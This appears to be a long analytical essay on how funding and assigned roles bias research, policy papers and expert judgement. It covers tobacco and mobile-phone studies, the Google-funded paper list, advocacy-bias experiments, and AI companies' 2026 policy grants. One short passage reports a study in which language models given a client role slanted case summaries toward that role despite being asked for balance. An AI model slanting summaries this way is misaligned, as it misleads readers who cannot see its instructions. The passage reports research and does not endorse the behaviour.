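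The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio is wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, because the calculation depends heavily on the two reviews in which authors with ties did not find passive smoking harmless. With three such reviews out of 31, the unadjusted odds ratio would have been 61, and with one it would have been 195. The estimate is therefore imprecise, but even an odds ratio of 16 would be a very strong association.

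Bero writes that methodological quality was not associated with the conclusions, but the interval for quality runs from below 0.1 to 67.5, which does not rule out a large effect in either direction. She also acknowledges grants from the American Cancer Society, which campaigns against smoking. By the standard she applies to others, this is a reason to check the count, though a great many reviews would have to be misclassified to close the gap between 94% and 13%.

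### Experiments on mobile phones

Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006), in *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, applied the same approach to mobile phones. They looked for experiments that exposed volunteers to the type of radiation phones emit and measured effects on things like brain waves, memory, hormones or headaches. Of 222 publications that looked relevant, 59 met their criteria. For each one, they recorded whether it reported at least one statistically significant effect, meaning a result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the radiation did nothing.

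| Source of funding | Experiments | At least one significant effect | Authors concluded "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms industry only | 12 | 4 (33%) | 10 |
| Public bodies or charities | 11 | 9 (82%) | 5 |
| Mixed, including industry | 14 | 10 (71%) | 4 |
| Not reported | 22 | 17 (77%) | 5 |

The odds of reporting an effect were 4 to 8 for industry-funded experiments and 9 to 2 for those with public or charitable funding, which gives an odds ratio of 0.11 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.78). The evidence for a funding effect is weaker here than for passive smoking because there are few experiments and the upper end of the interval is not far from 1.

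Huss and colleagues took more care than most readers could to keep funding from influencing their judgements. Two of them assessed the titles and abstracts without knowing who had funded or written the papers, and their classification matched that of the colleagues who did know. They also adjusted for study quality, size and other factors, though only one at a time because there were so few experiments. The odds ratio stayed between 0.04 and 0.14.

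The industry also paid for different experiments. Only 4 of its 12 put the antenna next to the ear, where people hold a phone, compared with 8 of the 11 that had public or charitable funding. Five of the industry's 12 measured hormones and none tested thinking or memory, while none of the 11 measured hormones and three tested thinking or memory. By choosing which experiments to fund, as the tobacco lawyers did, a phone company could get reassuring results without misreporting anything. The analysis adjusted for antenna position and type of outcome, but it included too few experiments to examine all these differences together.

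Counting significant effects is also a crude way to measure what an experiment found. An experimenter who tests 17 unrelated outcomes has about a 58% chance of at least one significant result even if the radiation does nothing. Industry-funded experiments reported the most outcomes, with a median of 17.5 against 10 in the publicly funded group, so one might have expected more flukes among them. They may have reported fewer significant results because the experimenters left some out, or because the outcomes in each experiment were closely related, which makes flukes rarer. Some of the effects in the other groups may also have been flukes.

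Huss and colleagues acknowledged that the bias could run the other way. If public agencies and charities tended to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda, they wrote, those studies might overestimate the effects. They did not claim that the effects were dangerous. They excluded one experiment because a company that sold radiation shields had paid for it. That was reasonable in a study of the telecoms industry, but it removed the only sponsor with a commercial interest in finding harm.

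The experiments with mixed funding had the best methods, and they reported effects about as often as those with no industry money. A public co-funder may limit what a company can do, but 14 experiments are too few to be confident of that.

### Deciding who paid

Studies that don't state their funding are another difficulty. In the mobile-phone table, more than a third of the experimenters gave no source of funding, and the last row shows that their results resembled those of the publicly funded group. The pattern seems to be different in nutrition research, where *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* describes a tendency for studies with unclear or undeclared industry ties to favour the products they examined. A study with no funding note could therefore have had company funding or not, and someone counting studies can't safely guess which.

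Even specialists disagree about who funded well-known research. In 2020 a team published a combined analysis of studies on phone use and tumours, including several by the Swedish researcher Lennart Hardell, whose group had linked phones to brain tumours. Two critics, one of whom had worked on the 2006 count with Huss, objected that the team had not mentioned that Hardell's studies received money from the telecoms industry and from pressure groups. In *Reply to Comment on Choi, Y.-J., et al*, the team apologised for the omission but pointed out that Hardell's conclusions were not what the industry would have wanted. Yet *Mobile phones and head tumours* describes the group as funded only by public bodies. Hardell's work is a striking exception to the funding effect only if the industry did help fund it.

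Interphone, a large international project on the same question, is hard to classify for a different reason. Two phone-industry associations helped fund it through the International Union Against Cancer, under agreements guaranteeing the researchers' independence. The funders could see results no more than seven days before publication. Coding any industry money as "industry" would put Interphone in the same category as a study that a phone company designed and edited itself.

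Counts that rely on disclosures also miss industry ties that authors conceal. Researchers gathered 826 articles on tobacco harm reduction, the policy of moving smokers to less dangerous products such as e-cigarettes, and found that about 49% endorsed it. Among articles without obvious industry funding, 41% supported the policy and 49% opposed it, according to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2019). If some authors hid their industry ties, this group would include industry-funded articles, and the real difference between funded and unfunded articles could be larger than it looks.

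Most of the articles endorsing harm reduction were letters, commentaries and reviews with no new data. These resemble the writing of lawyers and think tanks more than laboratory experiments do. They look the same as research articles in a list of references, which helps a company that wants to cite them in a court filing or a letter to a regulator.

### The list of Google papers

Counts are harder in law and policy. Law-review articles seldom mention funding, so researchers often can't tell how a paper was funded. Conclusions are also hard to classify, because a paper may support federal preemption on one condition and oppose it on another, as the RAND study of driverless cars did.

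The best-known attempt is *Google Academics Inc*, published in July 2017 by the Google Transparency Project, part of an American watchdog group called the Campaign for Accountability. It came out the same week as the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on Google's emails with professors. The project's researchers identified 329 papers from 2005 to 2017 on policy questions that mattered to Google, such as competition, copyright and privacy, whose authors had some financial link to the company. They classed 179 papers (54%) as directly funded. The other 150 had authors who worked for, or were affiliated with, an organisation that Google had funded. In 216 papers, about two-thirds of the total, the researchers found no acknowledgement of Google's money.

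That total combines directly and indirectly funded papers. Authors had left out the funding in 131 of the 150 indirect cases (87%) and 85 of the 179 direct ones (47%). Nondisclosure is much less damning in the indirect cases, because a professor whose university once received a grant from Google may never have heard of it. The project's researchers also wrote that authors had hidden even direct funding in 26% of cases, but they divided the 85 papers by all 329 instead of the 179 directly funded ones, and so understated their most serious finding.

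"Directly funded" also covers more than it suggests, because a paper could count if Google had paid its author for something else several years before. The researchers took the names of academics from Google's lists of award winners, searched for their policy papers, and kept those published after the year of the first award. They then searched for phrases such as "grant from Google". Finally, they looked for other papers by the authors they had already found, to catch those who thanked Google in one paper but not in another. This last step is a sensible way to find missing disclosures but a poor way to estimate how common they are, because it searches where they are most likely to be.

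The larger weakness is that the project's researchers collected only papers with a link to Google. They wrote that the "overwhelming majority" tended to support the company, but did not publish how many did or compare them with papers without such a link. In a table like the passive-smoking one, their published figures would fill in only the total for the top row, so no one can calculate a funding effect from them.

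The same gap affects what they wrote about timing. They found 113 papers on antitrust law, peaking in 2012, when American and European authorities were investigating Google. They took this as a sign that Google paid for papers when it needed them. Google may well have done so, but professors write about large investigations whether or not anyone pays them. Checking this would require knowing how many unfunded antitrust papers appeared that year.

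The researchers' argument about citations is weaker still. They counted nearly 6,000 citations to the 329 papers and attributed this reach mainly to Google-funded authors often citing one another. But by their own figures, 119 of the funded papers cited another funded paper, while more than 4,600 unfunded papers cited at least one, so funded authors wrote only about 2.5% of the citing articles. A more reasonable concern is that thousands of other scholars relied on the papers, often with no way of knowing that Google had funded them.

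### Google, the scholars and Oracle

Google's *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research* called the findings "highly misleading". Google complained that the group had attributed to it any work supported by an organisation that Google belonged to or had ever given money to, such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body. It also wrote that it required grant recipients to disclose its funding, and that many of the listed academics had strongly criticised the company, linking to three examples. Three critics among the academics who wrote 329 papers can't show that Google's money had no effect, but the group's researchers had no count of their own to rebut the examples.

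Some scholars were upset to be on the list. Aaron Perzanowski, a law professor, wrote that he had "never received a penny from Google". He was listed because a co-author's former employers had received Google money. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, had three papers on the list because his co-author Paul Schwartz had won a Google award in 2011. Annemarie Bridy had an unpaid affiliation with a Stanford centre that Google supported. Two former Google policy fellows objected that their papers came out years after their fellowships ended.

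The group responded three days after publication, in Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update*. It argued that if it ignored money paid to institutions, companies would simply fund the institution to avoid notice. It had labelled indirect funding separately so that readers could filter it out, and each entry named the author with the link to Google, so Perzanowski and Solove were not listed as funded themselves. It also argued that a scholar who had written five papers with Google's money could hardly approach a sixth as if it were the first, and that Google presumably had a reason for offering fellowships to promising students.

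The group removed Bridy's papers and corrected several other mistakes. It had wrongly accused two authors of failing to disclose funding, and had counted a 2014 fellowship as funding for a 2011 paper. Paul Ohm, of Georgetown University, pointed out an error in Google's favour: the group had missed his research centre, which Google supported. The corrections affected only about half a dozen papers and barely change the totals. Leaving out indirect funding has a far larger effect, removing 150 papers.

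The group is right that a grant to a centre can influence what its staff write, but it took this argument too far with Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford professor who wrote in favour of net neutrality. Stanford explained that her salary and research costs came from the law school's general budget, not from the centre Google had funded. The group replied that money is fungible, so a dollar from Google frees another dollar to be spent elsewhere. By that reasoning every Stanford professor is Google-funded, and the label would not distinguish one from another.

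Google wrote that the Campaign for Accountability refused to name its corporate funders, and that the only one publicly known was Oracle, a software company that was then suing Google for copyright infringement. The group did not name its backers in its reply to critics, although it urged academics to disclose theirs as broadly as possible.

Oracle's money doesn't make the list wrong. Anyone can check a paper for a funding note, and several of the people named did so within days. The choice of target is harder to check. Google claimed that Oracle had paid for "many hundreds" of articles, papers, conferences and reports, and that AT&T and other rivals did much the same, but gave no list. The project's method might have produced an equally bad result for Oracle, and a reader who saw only the Google list would think only Google did this.

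### Why an association is not an explanation

Barnes and Bero's odds ratio would be the same whether tobacco companies had recruited 31 reviewers who already doubted the harm (a selection effect), hired 31 neutral reviewers who then changed their views (an allegiance effect), or had their staff rewrite the conclusions, as sometimes happened. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* reconstructs one case of rewriting from the archive. A paid reviewer originally concluded that second-hand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. After Philip Morris executives intervened, he wrote that its role was "less well established".

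A funder can get favourable papers without changing anyone's mind, by choosing writers who already agree with it. In 2011 Google offered Daniel Crane, an antitrust professor at the University of Michigan, a grant for a paper on search neutrality, the idea that a search engine should not favour its owner's other products. Crane declined the money but wrote the paper anyway, and described himself in it as a sceptic of the idea, a view Google shared. Had he accepted, Google would have appeared to have bought his conclusion, although he would probably have written much the same thing.

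Authors' work from before their first payment would help separate the two effects, but the Google list can't be used for this because the project's main search included only papers published after the first award.

Funders can also create a funding effect by withholding studies, even if every author is impartial. Philip Morris bought a German research laboratory in 1970, and its executives in the United States decided which findings to release. According to Bero, the unpublished studies included evidence that the smoke drifting from the end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke the smoker inhales. A count of published papers would have missed these studies.

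Selection alone can still mislead readers. Of Barnes and Bero's 106 reviews, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking was harmless. Among reviews by authors without industry ties, the share was 13%. A legislator who counted all the reviews would have seen a serious scientific dispute rather than a minority opinion, even if no reviewer had ever changed a word for money.

A funding effect also doesn't show which side is right. There is now plenty of independent evidence on passive smoking. A large European study in 1998 estimated that non-smokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer, and American and Californian agencies had already concluded that second-hand smoke was harmful. We know from this research on smoke and disease that the reviewers with industry ties were mostly wrong. The odds ratio of 94 could not have shown this.

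Industry-funded studies of e-cigarettes seem to have agreed with the others. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a review from Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, included studies funded by tobacco and vaping companies. Its conclusions did not change when the reviewers repeated the analysis without those studies. A lawyer studying search neutrality could try something similar by setting aside the papers that Google or its rivals had funded and seeing which arguments the remaining authors still accept, but would first need to know which papers those companies had funded.

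## Experiments on advisers paid by one side

Experimenters can separate the selection effect from the allegiance effect by randomly assigning who works for which side. This isn't possible with counts of published papers, because sponsors choose their authors.

### Learning the role before or after reading the file

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Pairs of students read the same 27 pages of testimony, with one randomly assigned to play the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each student guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and named the settlement that a neutral outsider would consider fair. The judge had awarded $30,560, and a guess within $5,000 of that figure earned a one-dollar bonus (Autor, 2006, lecture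 notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). The pair then had 30 minutes to settle and lost money to "legal fees" for every five minutes of delay.

Half the pairs learned their roles before they read the file. The other half learned them after reading it and making their guesses, just before they bargained. The only difference was whether they had read the facts as a partisan. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned them later. In the first group, the motorcyclists guessed on average about $18,500 more than the drivers.

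The hypothesis, in Autor's summary, was that people find it easier to interpret evidence in a biased way than to change a fair estimate they have already made. If so, a scholar who formed a view of federal preemption years before working for any client should be swayed less than a lawyer who first considers the question after being hired. The client may still have chosen the scholar because of that view.

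Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results. Samuel Issacharoff, who co-wrote the 1995 paper, acknowledged support from the Shell Oil Foundation. The paper also opens with a statistic that suits companies wanting fewer trials, that only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent in asbestos suits reached the plaintiffs. But its main finding is equally unflattering to plaintiffs and defendants.

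### Law students as advocates

The students in the Texas case played the people in the dispute, who gain or lose by the result. A commissioned author is more like an advocate, who argues for someone else. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested advocates on a question of law. The participants were 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they held a short mock Supreme Court argument about whether two fund managers had broken the law by trading on inside information that reached them through a chain of other people. One student argued for the government, one for the fund managers, and one played a judge. Afterwards, they predicted the winner in an anonymous survey.

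About half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with a fifth of the fund managers' advocates and 40% of the judges. Most students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. In one semester Spamann assigned roles five days ahead, and the gap between the two sides was about the same, which suggests that the bias forms quickly and then changes little.

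Nobody knows who should have won that argument, but the experiment doesn't require an answer. The case had only one true chance of success, so if two randomly chosen groups estimate it differently, at least one group is wrong, though the method can't show which. An average gap of 30 points also doesn't mean that every student's prediction shifted. Spamann notes that the result would be the same if 70% of the students were unbiased and the rest changed their prediction to match their side.

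In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) assigned 468 students from twelve law schools to represent either the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case. Students who scored high on a questionnaire measuring dislike of ambiguity favoured their client more, both when predicting the judge's decision and when judging what would be fair.

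### Psychologists with the same case files

Murrie and colleagues tested experienced forensic experts, who might do better at the task than students, and misled them about who had hired them. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered 118 experts free training in two standard scoring tools, and 108 came back three weeks later to score offenders' files at $100 each. A retired lawyer gave each of them a 15-minute briefing, posing as a prosecutor to half and as defence counsel to the others. Only four participants guessed that it was an experiment.

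All the experts scored the same three main files. On a 40-point psychopathy checklist, those who thought they worked for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. The researchers then compared every possible pair of opposing experts, as a court might see them. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement between scorers should produce a gap that large, in that direction, less than 3% of the time.

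The gap was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. The psychopathy checklist asks for more judgement about character. Working for one side probably influences experts more where the rules leave more to judgement. If so, legal analysis is highly vulnerable to this influence, since lawyers have no scoring manual for deciding how much weight to give a 1990 appeals court decision.

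The scores don't show whether the experts knew they were favoring the side that paid them. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, distinguishes the "hired gun" from the expert who unconsciously slants testimony to be a good member of the team. The experts gave their scores to the lawyer who was paying them, so some may have deliberately tried to please him.

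### Auditors, and what advisers believe in private

Company auditors have a legal duty to be independent of the firm that pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outsider considering investing in it. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. When the auditors worked out the right figures themselves, those working for the company were again more generous to it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

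The eight-point gap is modest, but the auditors had good reason to be careful. The consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. The comparison group wasn't neutral either, because an adviser to a cautious investor has a reason to be strict. The gap is therefore the difference between two roles, and we can't tell from it how far either was from a fair reading.

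Moore and colleagues tested whether advisers believe their own slanted judgements by paying them to be accurate. They put 112 people, recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, into groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a company, each with an adviser. After reporting to their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a valuation that no client would see. Each adviser earned an extra $3 if this valuation fell within $3 million of $14 million, the figure set by a panel of eight professors.

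On average, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Since a deliberately slanted answer could only cost them money, most of them presumably believed their figures. They knew that their role might have affected their valuations but misjudged by how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

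### Why sincerity proves little

These results suggest that people's roles affect how they read evidence, even when they don't intend to mislead. Stark and Milyavsky recount that in an early version of the Texas experiment, students on each side remembered more arguments for their own side than for the other, and expected a judge to find their own arguments better. Someone later asked for a neutral opinion has to rely on these one-sided memories. Moore and colleagues add that a person who has publicly argued a position may come to believe it to avoid feeling like a hypocrite.

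Professionals find this bias hard to see in themselves. After the forensic experiment, the researchers sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to bias. Public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their noticing.

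When Paul Heald told the *Wall Street Journal* that Google's money had not affected his findings on copyright, he could have been honest and still poorly placed to know. An author's sincerity is weak evidence either way, because biased and unbiased authors would both say they were not influenced and believe it.

The same habit may affect which comparisons people choose. American teachers' unions and school boards often argue about pay by pointing to similar towns nearby. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* reports on research in which each side's list of comparable towns favoured its own case, and a small overlap between the lists strongly predicted a strike. Forensic experts do something similar when they report an offender's risk score. In a survey of 109 of them, described in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*,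 those who usually worked for the defence preferred ways of reporting that made the risk look as low as possible. Neither study is an experiment, and negotiators may choose flattering towns on purpose, but an author who sincerely thinks the flattering comparison is fairer will produce the same slanted report.

### Experiments that found less

The allegiance effect doesn't always appear. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026), Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess a child's allegation of abuse. A letter told each participant, at random, that the defence, the child's lawyers or the court had hired them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the group told they were working for the child's lawyers rated the allegation's credibility at about 27 and the defence group at about 20, a difference that chance could explain.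 The court group gave the highest rating, 28, which the allegiance effect doesn't predict.

The hiring side affected which evidence participants thought most important. The researchers scored each person's chosen evidence from −1 (all favouring the defence) to +1 (all favouring the child). The defence's experts averaged about −0.88 and the child's experts about −0.69. Both groups leaned heavily towards the defence, so the case was probably too one-sided to leave much room for bias. The result is still relevant to commissioned reports, because two authors who reach similar conclusions may give readers different evidence.

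Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments that tried to create allegiance with letters from the defence or the prosecution, only one of which succeeded. A letter may be a weaker influence than a meeting with a lawyer and a $400 fee. The American experiment may also have happened to find an unusually large effect, and only repeating it in person with professionals would settle that. Marcus Boccaccini, one of the American experimenters, doubts that his team could do so, since forensic experts would no longer believe them.

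### What reduces the bias

In experiments, asking people to be fair or paying them for accuracy has done little to reduce bias. In two semesters, Spamann showed half the students a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points among those who saw it and 31 among the others in class. That difference is well within chance, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which a €100 prize for correctly predicting a court's ruling did not reduce bias among people playing prosecutors and defence lawyers.

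Having people list the weaknesses of their own side did reduce the bias in the laboratory. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) returned to the Texas case with 98 business students and asked half of them to do this. The gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in those pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others, and 4% failed to settle, compared with 35%. Telling people about the bias had not worked in earlier tests, because they expected their opponent to show it and thought themselves immune. Writing an essay on the other side's point of view didn't work either.

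The remedy looks weaker outside those conditions. Stark and Milyavsky found that listing weaknesses reduced bias in students' predictions but not in their judgements of fairness. It failed when other researchers tried it on practising lawyers with real cases, perhaps because the lawyers had more invested in winning.

### Language models with a client

Lawyers now also ask language models to summarise cases, sometimes instructing them to take a role such as defence attorney. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) proposes a way to detect whether such an instruction changes which facts and legal reasons a summary of a court decision includes. Models tended to select material that suited the assigned role, even when the instructions also asked for balance. Models have no fees or clients, so payment isn't needed to produce a slanted selection. The experiment can't show whether the same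 thing happens in people, because a model told to act as a defence attorney may just be following the instruction. The finding still matters to anyone who reads a summary without seeing the instructions behind it.

### From a short task to a law-firm report

None of these experiments involved a sponsor paying a law firm for a white paper, and the differences don't all affect bias in the same direction. The fees were tiny, while Google paid some academics up to $400,000. A larger sum gives an author more reason to shade a text deliberately, but it may have less effect on sincere bias. Moore and colleagues paid some advisers a flat $9 and gave others a share of the client's gains. They found no significant difference between the two groups' private valuations, but with fewer than 20 advisers in each group they could easily have missed one.

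Report writers also have months instead of minutes, but the research gives little reason to expect that the extra time helps them find the evidence against their client. Spamann cites a study of law students who had typically spent more than 30 hours preparing one side of a mock appeal and still thought that the merits favoured it. In Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992), negotiators with more background material made more self-serving judgements. Participants in most of these experiments also received identical files, whereas a lawyer writing a report decides which cases to look up, and working for one side can influence that choice too.

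Concern for reputation should reduce this bias, at least in claims that opponents can check. A firm that misquotes a statute will look foolish, whereas an anonymous student in an experiment loses nothing by making a bad prediction. Reputation does less to discourage a slanted comparison or a missing case, which few readers will notice. A firm that mainly defends companies also needs a good reputation among them, which could encourage bias in their favor.

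The hope of repeat business probably increases the slant. Moore and colleagues let some clients reward their advisers with future work worth up to $10. About 56% of these advisers urged the client to take a more extreme position, compared with 28% of advisers on a flat fee. They accepted the client's valuation unchanged only 17% of the time, against 50% for the flat-fee group, but most of their changes pushed it further in the client's favour. The groups were small, so the exact figures are unreliable.

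The experimenters also asked people to set aside their role as advocates before giving their opinions, and most presumably tried. A firm writing a white paper for a trade association may not try to do this, because the association is paying for a case in its favour. The slant in such a paper could be much larger than in any of these experiments, and it need not reflect what the lawyers believe. The experiments are a better match for the firm's confidential advice on whether to settle a lawsuit, because the client loses money if that advice is wrong.

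## AI company funding of policy research

Most readers will assume that a law firm's white paper for a trade association favors the client. Grant-funded research is harder to judge because it carries the name of the think tank or university that applied for the money. In 2026 the largest AI companies publicly announced many such grants, and some published terms, so outsiders can partly check who controls the work.

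### OpenAI's fourteen awards

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* set out policy ideas and offered to fund work on them with grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using the company's models. More than 400 people and organisations responded. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) listed 14 winning projects, which will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, run for six months and report in 2027. The cash averages about $71,000 a project, which is too little to make a large think tank dependent on OpenAI, though it may matter more to a small one.

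Chalfant (2026) noted in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the recipients of OpenAI's funding came from across the political spectrum. The conservative American Enterprise Institute will use its award for a joint commission on AI and jobs with the liberal Urban Institute. The Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits that belong to a person rather than a job, including insurance that pays out after broad changes in an occupation. The Tax Foundation will study how to raise revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits. Outside the United States, a hospital in São Paulo will test an AI system for organising patients' records, and Yonsei University in South Korea will use AI to assess how well the National Assembly oversees the government.

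Five of the projects, including Yonsei's, concern what OpenAI calls resilience. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear and biological catastrophes, will look for lawful ways for countries to share information about AI and biological risks. The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself without control, and work out who should respond. OpenAI's funding of this work suggests that it wants more than flattering research.

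Other topics suit OpenAI whatever the researchers conclude. The Abundance Institute will compare how American states can expand their electricity supply to meet demand from data centres, which OpenAI needs. The European Centre for International Political Economy will develop a framework for a "Right to AI", and a Brazilian mathematics institute will evaluate the same idea. A government that gave its citizens a right to AI would presumably have to buy it from a supplier such as OpenAI.

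*OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, published in Tech Policy Press, argued that OpenAI's April paper contained ideas the company had helped to defeat in California, and that its grants were for research to advance its own proposals. The second complaint is slightly unfair, because OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) asked each applicant to name the OpenAI proposal that the work would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". But OpenAI's summaries don't present any of the 14 winners as challenging a proposal. The summaries are only a few sentences long, though, and one winner, the Tax Foundation, could easily end up disagreeing with OpenAI.

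### The other companies

| Company and programme | Money | Size of each award |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, industrial policy grants | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | About $71,000 on average, plus credits |
| OpenAI, Economic Research Exchange | Total not announced | $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant |
| OpenAI, research on teenagers | $5 million | Up to $1 million |
| Anthropic, Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | Mostly $5 million to $30 million |
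| Google, Digital Futures Fund | Over $35 million since 2023 | Not announced |
| Microsoft, AI Economy Institute (second call) | Total not announced | $75,000, plus travel |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has by far the largest fund. According to the company's paper *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), the fund will pay for large experiments on policies such as retraining, wage insurance and guaranteed jobs. Each project would cost $5 million to $30 million, so the money would cover about 7 to 40 of them. Anthropic had earlier offered economists grants of $10,000 to $50,000 but found that it couldn't manage many small grants at once.

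Large grants are useful because a good trial of guaranteed income costs millions and few other funders would pay for one. They also make researchers dependent on the sponsor. A professor who falls out with the sponsor of a $20,000 grant can find the money elsewhere, but a team that has hired thirty people to run a $20 million trial would find it much harder to replace the money. Feldman and colleagues wanted research centres to avoid this kind of reliance on one sponsor.

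Google started earlier, through its charitable arm. *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI* (Gosselink, 2023) announced a $20 million fund, and Axios' *Google pledges $20 million for responsible AI fund* (2023) listed the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and the Aspen Institute among the first recipients. *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (Johnson, 2026) announced another $15 million and named four new recipients, including the conservative group American Compass and the Urban Institute.

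Some organisations now have ties to several of these companies. The Urban Institute has received Google funding and is a partner in the commission that OpenAI is helping to fund. The Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels won an OpenAI award, and two of its researchers are on Microsoft's 2026 list of fellows. An organisation with several sponsors can more easily risk offending one of them. This helps less if the sponsors all want the same thing, a concern Feldman and colleagues also raised. Every company here would like governments to encourage the use of AI.

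Meta, the owner of Facebook, seems to do less of this in public. Meta (2025) mentioned launching a report with the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, in an announcement that also promoted its scheme to place AI specialists in government. Its older awards went mainly to university researchers. According to Meta, those it gave as gifts came with a standard letter for the university to sign.

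### Who controls the research

Of the five controls, the companies have published most about the first two, the question and the choice of author.

Each company sets the broad subject and lets applicants write their own question within it. Microsoft asked what conditions explain why some countries adopt AI faster than others, and favoured proposals about barriers to its spread and ways to overcome them. A researcher could answer that question honestly and well, but the word "barrier" implies that faster adoption is better. Google's subjects include the energy needed "to power AI leadership". Anthropic's agenda covers how to protect workers from disruption and share the gains from AI, which assumes that the technology will keep advancing quickly. However, it also includes taxes on AI companies' profits and on computing power, which could cost Anthropic a great deal.

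The companies also choose the researchers. In Microsoft's *AI Economy Institute (AIEI) Program*, reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and fit with the institute's mission counted for a fifth of the total. That mission is to support the spread of AI in a way that is "intentional, inclusive, and informed" by research. A researcher sceptical of that mission could still win funding, but would be at a disadvantage.

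In *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), OpenAI said reviewers would consider whether people could trust a project's results even if those results were bad news for AI companies. But the reviewers were a panel of internal experts and advisers, who also considered how well a project complemented OpenAI's own research. Meta gave up more control over a set of British fellowships. According to BTW Media's *Meta puts $1.3 million into UK AI fellowships*, an academy ran the scheme and Meta had no say in who won or what they wrote.

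The companies have published less about who approves the text. The strictest published terms are for the Economic Research Exchange, through which OpenAI (2026) offered economists access to data on how people use its products. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement, share interim findings with OpenAI's economists, and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI promised them independence in design and analysis, but said it would coordinate publication to ensure "accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance, and appropriate context".

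Reviewing a draft for privacy is reasonable when the data come from the company's customers, and Feldman and colleagues' letter allows a funder to block publication only for that reason. "Appropriate context" is a much looser standard. If an economist found that firms using ChatGPT hire fewer graduates, OpenAI might ask for a paragraph on firms that hired more, which could be a fair correction or could obscure the result. The terms don't specify what happens if the economist refuses, but they are preliminary, and the contract each researcher signs may be clearer.

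Like Alan Krueger in his work with Uber, the economists can analyse the data freely, but they have only the data that the company agrees to share.

For the research on teenagers, OpenAI requires an interim update, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report to the company. It "strongly" encourages publication but does not require it. A team could therefore find that a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier and report this only to OpenAI. Although the team would have made that choice itself, perhaps because the study was small, the public record would still be skewed in the company's favor. Publishing the title and final report of every funded project would be an inexpensive solution.

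Microsoft requires an article in an open-access journal, which makes award winners less likely to leave results unpublished. They meet online every two weeks and present preliminary results in person to other award winners and Microsoft's leaders before submitting the article. Microsoft says the relationship may continue through commissioned studies or consulting. An economist who presents unwelcome findings to a possible future employer is in much the same position as the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment who hoped for repeat business, but the economist also has an academic reputation to protect.

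The companies name many of the people they pay, but someone reading a think tank's report in 2028 won't have seen a press release from 2026, so the report itself needs a note disclosing the funding. The published instructions for OpenAI's policy grants do not mention such a note, nor do they mention editing or approval. Some recipients will disclose their funding anyway. For example, the Progressive Policy Institute (2026) reposted the news story about its award on its website.

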